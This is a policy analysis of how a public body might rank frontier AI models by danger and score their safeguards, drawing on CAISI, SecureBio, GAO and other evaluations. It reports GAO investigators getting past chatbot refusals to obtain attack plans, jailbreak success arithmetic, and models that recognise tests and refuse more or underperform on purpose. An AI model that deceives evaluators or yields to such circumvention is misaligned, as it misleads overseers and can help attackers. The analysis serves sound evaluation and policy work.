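The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead grades the same nine companies on how responsibly they behave. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, including whistleblower protection, military use and support for outside research. Some indicators, such as safety benchmarks, concern the models, but most concern the companies.

| Company | Systemic Risk Index, worst case | AI Safety Index |
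|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B | C |
| xAI | C+ | F |
| Z.ai | C+ | D− |
| Google | C | C |
| Alibaba | C | D− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | F+ | F |

xAI comes third on the dashboard and seventh in the Future of Life Institute's index. Both results could be right, since a company with weak governance can still train its models to refuse harmful requests. The reverse matters more for the proposed body. A careful company may build the model with the most dangerous abilities, and its good conduct doesn't reduce what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

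### How CAISI compares American and Chinese models

CAISI has published a scale with a properly defined unit, though it measures general capability. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, using this formula:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability))

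On CAISI's scale, a model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and each extra 200 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by about three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek gives it about 14 times the odds of success on the same task. If DeepSeek has an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

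CAISI met most of the requirements for a fair comparison. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, included private tests that developers couldn't train on, and controlled the computing budgets and the software that let models use tools. The choice of tests greatly affected the result. DeepSeek's model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, but it matched an American model released about eight months earlier on the benchmarks CAISI chose.

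The combined score gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. That is reasonable for measuring general progress, but a danger ranking shouldn't rate a model as more dangerous for being good at competition mathematics. On the hacking test alone, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini both scored 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

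The same method could probably measure uplift. Researchers would give stand-ins for dangerous tasks to one group of novices with only the internet and to a separate group with each model, then treat each group as a single student. A model's uplift would be the distance on the scale between its group and the internet-only group. The body could then combine easy and hard tasks without treating them as equally difficult.

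CAISI also compared the cost of running DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both could solve. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. A ranking by cost would therefore depend on the task, even without counting the attacker's own time and materials.

CAISI's later work on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, focused on hacking. CAISI explains that its estimate of the model's overall cyber capability has an unusually wide margin of error because it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports results from both CAISI and its British counterpart. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. But neither Chinese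 model achieved a full exploit on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on 20.

Kimi K3 therefore looks about 60% as good as the American models on one measure and completely incapable on the other. Both figures are correct, because partial progress measures how close a model is to a dangerous ability, while complete attacks measure whether it has that ability now. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, but it completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can try ten times may need only one success.

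### Refusals and ceilings in biology tests

In biology, refusals make models harder to compare. In April, SecureBio (2026) tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had switched off the filters for biological content. The model refused almost none of the questions in a test about dangerous human pathogens, while Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both of those models scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

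Those scores come from different sets of questions, so they don't show which model has more knowledge. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers 7 of the other 10 correctly. Its score is 70% if testers leave out refusals and 7% if they count them as failures. The 70% figure is closer to the model's ability, though the 10 questions may have been unusually easy, while the 7% figure is closer to what an ordinary user gets. A ranking would be meaningless if testers didn't treat refusals the same way for every model.

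Even a refusal is sometimes hard to recognise. On one protein design task, GPT-5.5 said it was refusing in every run but still earned points, because it then described an "alternative" that answered much of the original question. GPT-5.5 also refused harmful prompts less often than GPT-5.4, but SecureBio couldn't draw a conclusion from this because GPT-5.4 had taken the same test with its filters on.

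Comparisons with human experts are becoming less able to distinguish between models. On SecureBio's 322-question virology test, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken it. It also ranked at the 100th percentile of experts on three other knowledge tests, but so had earlier OpenAI models, so the percentile no longer separates them. Raw scores can still rise, since GPT-5.5 got nearly half of the virology questions wrong. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that models were rapidly passing expert baselines.

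A test is saturated when nearly every model gets nearly every question right, and small differences in score then mean little. In CAISI's comparison, all four models scored between 92% and 99% on one mathematics competition, while their scores on a private software test ranged from 41% to 78%. A danger scale could add harder tasks every year or so and keep some old ones, so that statisticians could link new results to earlier ones.

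### What happened when institutes tested together

Comparable elicitation takes more than giving every model the same settings. Institutes from eight countries and the European Commission learned this in a joint test of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It was their third such exercise, according to UK AISI, and the results came out in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), focuses on how to test agents and does not try to rank them.

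In the hacking part, the institutes compared two open models. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random, reduced one model's accuracy but barely affected the other's. One also gave up much sooner. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend finding good settings for each model before the full test. Identical settings would favour whichever model they suited, but a body that tuned each model separately would have to show it had tried equally hard with each.

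Faults in the test can also distort a comparison. Signs of bugs in the simulated computers appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The models could have worked around these bugs, but some failures may still reflect the test more than the models' hacking ability.

The other part of the exercise tested, in nine languages, whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The gap between the models depended on the language. According to the French institute, a large closed model behaved safely in 60% of English tasks and a small open model in 24%. In French the figures were 51% and 35%, and on the French fraud tasks the two models were practically equal.

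A higher pass rate didn't always mean a safer model. In Farsi, both models often failed to operate the translated tools, so they left harmful tasks half finished. The Canadian institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. The French institute found a single overall pass rate extremely difficult to interpret, because some tasks required the agent to refuse and others required it to finish the task safely. It recommends reporting each kind of task separately.

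Graders disagreed too. The institutes used two language models as judges and had people check the results. On the Farsi tasks, the judges' verdicts differed from the human ones 22% and 27% of the time. A ranking that relied on one automatic judge could easily reverse the order of two similar models.

### What developers leave out of their reports

A body that relied on developers' results would need to know how each company had run its tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Their checklist asks for:

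- the danger the test concerns, and what result would rule it in or out
- the number and type of questions, and how graders marked them
- the exact version of the model, its active safeguards and the elicitation methods
- average or best scores, with their margins of error
- a human comparison, or a reason for not having one
- the conclusions, including what evidence would have changed them

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to show it to an independent third party, such as a government safety institute, which would then provide a statement for the public report. The proposed body would be well suited to this role.

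Reed and two colleagues, all of whom had helped write the STREAM standard, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports dated from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed at the time. Of the standard's 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. No company gave an example question, full details of its elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have disproved its conclusions.

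The missing details can change how readers interpret a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons favors Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

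These reports are well over a year old, and developers may have improved since. STREAM would still be a sensible minimum standard for files sent to a central body, but complete reports wouldn't be enough to rank models, because STREAM covers how developers describe a test, not how good the test is. Its first version also leaves out red-teaming and human uplift trials, which provide most of the evidence needed to rank models by uplift.

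### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. Emmerson and colleagues warn that when a benchmark lacks a realistic setting, a model may answer knowing that it is being evaluated. It might then refuse more often than usual, which would make its safeguards look better, or answer badly on purpose, which would hide a dangerous ability.

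The effect could be large enough to change a ranking. Suppose the safeguards of the imaginary Model A are mainly trained refusals, which stop 90% of harmful attempts when the model recognises a test but only 50% in ordinary use. Its true residual uplift is then 15 points instead of 3, which moves it from the safest of the three models to the most dangerous. The ranking might not change if every model behaved this way to the same degree, but there is no reason to expect that.

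The dashboard's results suggest how much the setting matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety score fell from 72.1 on the original questions to 51.5 in the simulated workplace scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 85.8 to 90.7. DeepSeek's drop would fit a model that behaves better when a question looks like a test, but it could also have memorised refusals to well-known questions or responded to the extra pressure in the scenarios. A language model wrote the scenarios, and Claude may have recognised them as artificial, so its higher score does not prove that it behaves consistently.

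The body could run the same request in an obvious test and in a realistic setting, and publish the difference between the model's responses. It could also compare test results with the model's responses to similar requests from real users, if the developer provided anonymised records. Models may be less likely to detect that they are being tested in long trials with human volunteers, because the volunteers' questions come up naturally over days or weeks of work and closely resemble those of other beginners.

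## Whether countermeasures can be scored

The imaginary Model A ranked as the least dangerous of three models only while its safeguards stopped 90% of harmful attempts. To produce such a figure for a real model, testers have to decide who is making the attempts and how hard they try. A rater could then score safeguards in at least four ways:

- the share of harmful requests they stop
- the hours that skilled testers need to defeat them
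- the time the developer takes to notice a failure and repair it
- the share of harmless requests they wrongly refuse

The first and last are the easiest to measure, because testers can send the same questions to every model and count the refusals. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 542 biology questions that 15 specialists wrote by hand. Models should refuse to answer 249 of them for ordinary users because the topics could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern research with notable potential for misuse, which models should discuss only with verified scientists. The other 144 are harmless, and models should answer them all.

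Without the harmless questions, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Marshall and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 32 models, in which those that blocked more toxic requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested AI agents on research tasks, found that leading models missed many concealed threats and also refused a significant share of routine work.

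Suppose a service receives a million biology questions, of which 100 are harmful. Safeguard X stops 98% of the harmful questions and wrongly refuses 30% of the harmless ones. Safeguard Y stops 90% and wrongly refuses 2%. X lets through 2 harmful questions instead of 10, but it refuses about 280,000 more harmless ones, or 35,000 for each extra harmful question it stops. That tradeoff might be reasonable if answers to the harmful questions could help someone start an epidemic, and terrible if those answers are in any textbook. The body should publish both rates, because a combined score would hide this tradeoff.

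Expert effort takes more work to measure but is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards, but it and other testers found none in thousands of hours of attacks on Fable's. This suggests that Fable's were stronger, but a fair comparison would need testers of similar skill and a record of the hours they spent on each product. The result also depends on what kind of jailbreak testers look for, since Amazon's researchers later found a narrower way around Fable's safeguards.

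Repair time is the hardest of the four to measure. Anthropic had a filter against Amazon's technique within three weeks of the warning to the White House. But repair time should be counted from when an attacker first gets through, and a developer may never learn when that was.

AI developers themselves regard parts of this question as unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) doesn't recommend an ideal combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure safeguards' resistance to new kinds of attack.

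### A percentage needs an attacker

Some pass marks already exist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes xAI's safety policy, which requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends that models refuse at least 80% of each of two sets of harmful questions.

These figures sound reassuring until someone tries more than once. If safeguards stop a share *s* of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, an attacker who makes *n* attempts has this chance of getting through at least once:

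1 − *s*^*n*

| Share of attempts stopped | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, which improves their chances, but a developer can limit their attempts by suspending suspicious accounts. Safeguards that stop 95% of requests and reliably shut an attacker out after three attempts would let about 14% of attackers through. That is much better than stopping 99% of requests but allowing 100 attempts, though the 99% safeguards would score higher on a test that only counts refusals.

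Developers also combine several safeguards, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as a way to limit the impact of any single failure. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of requests get past all three, but if they all miss the same requests, 10% get through. The body would have to attack the whole product, because it can't work out the combined protection from separate scores.

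Two tests of popular chatbots show how much the choice of attacker can matter. In one, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence, according to GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Claude discouraged the supposed attackers in 76% of responses, while Meta AI helped in 97%. More persistent government investigators, however, obtained attack-planning information from all four chatbots they tested, including Claude. The two tests used different questions, and perhaps different versions of the models, but a safeguard could easily deter a teenager but fail against an investigator who has a day to work on it.

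The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, specifies an attacker who uses widely accessible jailbreaks. In its tests of safeguards against weapons development and hacking, robustness varied substantially between providers and between the two fields, and multiple frontier models fell short of a minimal standard. Meeting that standard would show only that a safeguard resists known attacks.

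An attacker can also use several models. Marshall and colleagues warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which the attacker takes each question to whichever model will answer it. If one model refuses half of the necessary questions and another refuses the other half, the attacker gets every answer, though each model would score 50%. The body could check for this by reporting how many dangerous questions at least one leading model answers.

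### What the Government Accountability Office did

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out inquiries for Congress, ran the second chatbot test after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to look into how people could misuse commercial AI tools. Its staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, and GAO released the results on 18 November.

GAO randomly assigned two AI platforms to each of two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and sabotage of the power grid to damage the economy, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removed information and suspended accounts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques and that each platform produced an attack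 plan in less than 12 hours. GAO withheld its prompts and methods and did not disclose which company's product gave which result.

MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and judged the plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports some errors, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date that didn't match the intended event. GAO did not test every instruction, and it assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

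GAO had no comparison group that used only the internet. In its summary, GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but claims that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Anthropic objected that GAO had no measure of uplift without a baseline. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK. The "weeks or months" figure is therefore an estimate. It could be right, but the investigators contributed their own knowledge, and nobody measured how quickly they could have written a plan with a search engine.

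All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Their other replies, which FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* summarises, differed more:

- Anthropic said it layers its protections because it assumes that any single one can fail. It also objected to comparisons between models that had faced different scenarios.
- Google pointed to its checks before launch and its ban on dangerous uses.
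- OpenAI welcomed the work but, according to IBTimes UK, complained that the report didn't always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own.
- SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said GAO had used paid American accounts, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones and moderates differently.

The percentage of responses a company considers acceptable can be a poor measure of whether users can get dangerous information from its model. GAO sent one company more than 300 prompts. The company classified a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as steering the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that investigators still got the information they were after. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and identified three that broke its policies. If those three were among the 325, over 99% of the ChatGPT responses were acceptable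 by OpenAI's standards, but GAO still obtained information it considered usable in an attack.

GAO's test is good evidence that ordinary paying customers could defeat the safeguards on four leading products in the spring of 2026, but it can't be used to rank them. GAO accepted that the trials were too few for statistical significance and didn't allow comparisons between platforms. All four products failed, so they would get the same score anyway.

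A test that could rank the platforms would put each one through both scenarios, with several teams on each and others using only the internet. Five teams for each combination would mean 50 trials, or up to 600 team-hours if each team had 12 hours. Recording how long each team took would help distinguish between platforms that all eventually failed. Fifty trials would probably still reveal only large differences, but running them would be a modest amount of work for a government office.

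### Seven recommendations for a common standard

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 technical report that has not had formal peer review, starts from the lack of any agreed way to judge safeguards. Its seven recommendations are, in outline:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often they block harmless prompts.
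2. Report in a standard form how easily people can get around the safeguards, and how the model performs once they have.
3. Judge safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model.
4. Specify how safeguards must become stronger as the model's biological uplift increases, even within one capability tier.
5. Report how the developer reassesses and updates its safeguards in response to new findings.
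6. Set up trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other oversight wherever those researchers get a model with looser restrictions.

The second recommendation links the safeguard score to uplift. A technique that gets past a filter but leaves the model giving confused answers is less dangerous than one that brings out the model's full ability, but both would add equally to a count of successful attacks.

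SpaceXAI's reply to GAO illustrates why the third is necessary. If Grok's moderation varies by type of account, one score for Grok would be wrong for many of its users. *BioSecBench-Refusal* likewise argues against holding a public chatbot to the same standard as a restricted platform for verified scientists.

GovAI also sketches how the results could feed into composite "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a product's protection is adequate against different attackers. This is probably the most useful form for a score. An imaginary example shows how it could affect a ranking:

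| Attackers who get dangerous help, out of 100 | Product 1 | Product 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user, one session | 1 | 10 |
| Persistent novice, 12 hours | 20 | 15 |
| Specialist team, 200 hours | 90 | 60 |

Product 1 is safer against casual users and Product 2 is safer against everyone else, so officials worried about impulsive violence would prefer Product 1, while those worried about terrorist groups would prefer Product 2. The body could not sensibly average the rows without knowing how many attackers of each type there were and how much harm each could do.

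GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations concentrate on safeguards in the model and don't fully cover other protections, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Levels based on today's evidence would therefore give too little credit to a developer that is quick to spot and remove dangerous users. GAO's test offers little evidence of how well developers do this. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether that was a safety measure or an error.

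### How quickly a score expires

GAO tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). The results became public about half a year later. By then, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra, and all four companies claimed to have strengthened their safeguards. A buyer choosing a chatbot in November would have learned little from the results about the current products.

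A safeguard score applies to one combination of model, filters and account rules. A software update can change any of these, for better or worse. If the developer loosens a filter because customers complain about refusals, more harmful requests may get through, and a new model may respond differently to the same filter. Connecting the model to other software can also matter. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent and a specialised biology tool may together have abilities that testers wouldn't notice in either alone. The score can also become outdated without an update, if someone discovers a new jailbreak and shares it.

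Retesting a model with old prompts isn't enough to score a countermeasure. OpenAI ran the requests from GAO's test on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, including refusals of the prompts behind the three bad responses. That is encouraging, but a real attacker who met those refusals would try something else. A developer that knows the test prompts could also block them without making the product much harder to attack. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. A public body should grant such requests and then use fresh prompts for the next score.

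The body could run a quick automatic test after every update and bring in expert attackers after major ones. Each score would carry a date and a product version, and would lapse if the developer made a significant change without a new test. Developers would have to report their changes, since outsiders often can't see them.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measures fail for open-weight models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks and defences, presents monitoring after release as a safeguard for models that their developer still controls. Once people have downloaded a model, a fix protects only those who choose to install it, and a refusal rate describes the model as released, before anyone has retrained it.

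A rater can still measure how much work it takes to undo the protections built into the model itself. The newsletter *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) describes a small case study by GovAI that suggests it may take little. Over two days in March, an AI engineer with no background in biology used the coding agent Claude Code to further train Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, on viruses that infect people. The study suggests that specialist knowledge is a weaker barrier to such changes than it used to be, and that better coding agents can weaken an open model's protections long after its release. It doesn't show that the retrained model could help anyone make a virus.

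An open model's entry should therefore show what the model can do without safeguards and how much effort it takes to restore anything its developer tried to remove. It should not include a repair time, which would be meaningless for an open model.

### Protection outside the model

Some countermeasures don't depend on which model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. These checks apply whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open model or a library. Letters calling for such screening appeared in early June 2026, according to mattsbiodefense. The Frontier Model Forum recommends measures across society to complement technical safeguards.

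Suppose 10% of would-be attackers can work out how to make a virus using the internet, 20% can with one model and 40% can with another. If half of those who know how can also get the DNA, then 5%, 10% and 20% of would-be attackers have both. If screening cuts the share who can get the DNA from 50% to 5%, those figures fall to 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The danger from both models drops by nine-tenths, but their order stays the same, as would their scores on any test that covered only knowledge. A government that judged its progress by the ranking would therefore miss the improvement.

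Screening and model safeguards still depend on each other to some extent. Marshall and colleagues say models should refuse to give ordinary users detailed advice on evading DNA screening, because a model that gave good advice on this would weaken the protection screening provides against all the other models. Screening also does nothing to stop a bomb or an attack on the power grid, the two scenarios GAO tested. Homeland Security News Wire argues that the importance of a weak chatbot safeguard in those scenarios depends on the other defences behind it, most of which are unfinished.

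## Whether a government body could get full reports and judge them independently

GAO could test four chatbots without asking permission because it used ordinary paid accounts. But an office that wants to see a model with its safeguards off, or read what the developer's own testers found, needs the developer's consent or the legal authority to proceed without it.

### What US law can compel

The Defense Production Act is probably the US government's strongest existing power to demand these reports. It lets the president require companies to answer questions and hand over records, so that officials can assess the industries that national defence depends on. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Executive Order 14110 relied on the act to collect red-team results, but the order ended before any court had decided whether the act allows this.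 Critics argued that Congress meant the act for supply chains and military production, not for the safety of commercial software.

A president could try again, but the act is better suited to collecting results than to ranking models. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government can't publish its answers unless the president finds that withholding them would be against the interests of national defence. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically. Ball and Frazier doubt that the act covers the model itself. If they are right, an office with no other power might only be able to read companies' files.

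A new statute could settle most of this. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would rely on licensed private auditors. As Sexton describes the bill, an auditor who finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But these reports wouldn't be enough to rank models, because they would cover only the most alarming ones and not those needed for comparison.

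### Trade secrets

Developers may object that full reports would expose trade secrets, but US law already protects these quite well. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company no longer has to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm to qualify. A separate law makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority.

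These protections become an obstacle when the body wants to publish something. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide data that companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government might owe compensation if it promised to keep data confidential and then disclosed them. The government owed nothing for data that Monsanto submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure.

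The body should therefore decide what it will publish before the first report arrives. Even then, developers might have a legal claim against publication, because they don't need the kind of permission to sell that Monsanto got for its pesticides in return for its data. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made each tobacco brand's ingredients public, partly because the companies got nothing comparable in return. Publishing a band such as "medium uplift" would be easier to defend than publishing an ingredient list, since a competitor could learn very little from it about how to build the model.

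### The compelled-speech objection

A developer could also argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually accept rules that make companies state plain facts about their products, but are much more suspicious of rules that make them express opinions.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. The court thought the requirement probably compelled speech, even though the assessments would have gone to the state and not to the public. So keeping red-team reports confidential might not keep a court from blocking a reporting law.

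Supporters of reporting reply that the California case concerned companies' opinions about content that children might see, whereas the number of novices who complete a laboratory task is a fact. The body could also ask only for facts, since "Forty of 100 novices finished the task" is much easier to defend as a required disclosure than "this model poses an unacceptable risk of terrorism". The safest option is for the government to run the tests and publish its own rating, because then the developer doesn't have to say anything. The government would still need access to the model, so the legal question would become whether it can require that access.

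### What companies did when nobody checked

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether 16 companies kept the promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

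| Indicator | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Takes part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-teams all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit in either of the last two rows. They earned the point for sharing with government through their testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Google and Microsoft have since signed agreements too, so they would probably earn the point in a repeat of the study.

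The scores measure only public evidence of what companies did. Most of the promises didn't require companies to publish anything, so a company that briefed officials privately could still score zero. The researchers also had to interpret vague promises, and the two people scoring each indicator initially agreed only about 76% of the time. Still, every company advertised its models' abilities, which helps to sell them, while far fewer left public evidence of work that customers and the government had given them little reason to do.

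### Whether penalties discourage testing

Penalties could change those incentives, but badly designed ones would make developers avoid finding out about dangers. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a thorough biology test will find something serious. The test costs $2 million. If the developer has to report a bad result, the government will delay the release, which will cost another $100 million. The expected cost of testing is then:

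$2 million + 0.2 × $100 million = $22 million

If the developer cared only about these costs, it would skip the test unless the expected penalty was higher. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation is far too low in this example. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, which would be enough even if the regulator caught only one offender in 20. Real developers have other reasons to test, including the risk of lawsuits, their reputation and a wish not to hurt anyone, but these don't remove the incentive to test less thoroughly.

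The law should therefore penalize developers for failing to test or for hiding a result, not for the result itself. A bad result may still lead to restrictions, so the law also has to define how much testing is enough. Otherwise, a developer could comply with only a few hours of elicitation. A developer could also have its lawyers commission the red-teaming and then claim that the reports are privileged. US law generally protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the body should ask for the raw results.

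Chemical regulation offers some evidence that fines work better alongside leniency. American chemical companies have to tell the EPA when they learn that a substance presents a substantial risk. In 1991 the agency offered capped penalties to companies that searched their old files and reported what they had missed. More than 100 companies sent in roughly 10,000 studies and reports. Companies had evidently not submitted these under the legal duty alone, but they might have ignored the offer if they hadn't feared larger fines.

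### What aviation does differently

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood the approach near Washington and their airliner hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

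1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker reports a problem to NASA.
2. NASA analysts read the report and, if necessary, call the person for details.
3. They remove names and other identifying information, then share the lesson with the industry.
4. The FAA agrees not to use the report against the person, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of an unintentional violation some other way, someone who reported within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or suspension.

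NASA, which can't punish the people who report to it, has received more than 2 million reports. CAISI could play a similar role for AI, since it can't punish developers either. This would be most useful for near misses, which people are most likely to leave unreported if they expect punishment.

But anonymity is much harder to protect with a handful of frontier developers than with hundreds of thousands of pilots. A report that "a model escaped its test environment in July" might identify the company even without naming it. A confidential channel for individual employees would be closer to NASA's system. An engineer could use it to report that a team had stopped testing early to meet a launch date.

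The body also couldn't use protected reports to rank models. NASA warns that its reports don't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to send them. An AI company with many reports might have the most dangerous models or just the most honest staff. The body would probably need to base any ranking on compulsory standard tests, with fines for evasion, and use protected reporting for near misses.

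### How much testing $10 million buys

FedScoop reported that CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in the previous two years. Congress provided "up to" that amount, according to the text that Federal Budget IQ quotes, so the $10 million is a ceiling. Sexton's figure of $15 million may include money from elsewhere, but the memo doesn't explain the difference. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, which would make UK AISI's budget roughly $80 million.

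UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI could pay for at most 40 on $10 million, with nothing left for computing or volunteers. The Associated Press reports that CAISI has also lost staff.

If CAISI had spent its entire budget for two years on its first 40 evaluations, each would have cost $500,000. That could pay for a serious attempt to break a model's safeguards, but it would fall far short of the cost of a large human trial. The trial by Hong and colleagues gave each participant up to 156 hours in the laboratory. Paying 1,000 volunteers $20 an hour for that long would cost about $3.1 million, not counting laboratories, supplies or graders.

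Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year. FedScoop quotes him as saying that the office will eventually need closer to $100 million. Sexton notes that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supports that figure too. An imaginary budget shows roughly what it could buy if developers released 20 major models a year:

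| Item | Assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts attacking the models | 20 models, 5 dangers each, 200 hours per danger at $200 an hour | $4 million |
| Large laboratory trials | 4 trials at $10 million each | $40 million |
| Permanent staff | 150 people at $250,000 each | $37.5 million |
| Computing, security and everything else | What remains | $18.5 million |

With $10 million, the body could pay for the outside experts and 24 permanent staff, but no laboratory trials. It could therefore compare safeguards reasonably well, but would have to estimate uplift mostly from cheap computer tests. Even $100 million would cover trials for only a fifth of the models.

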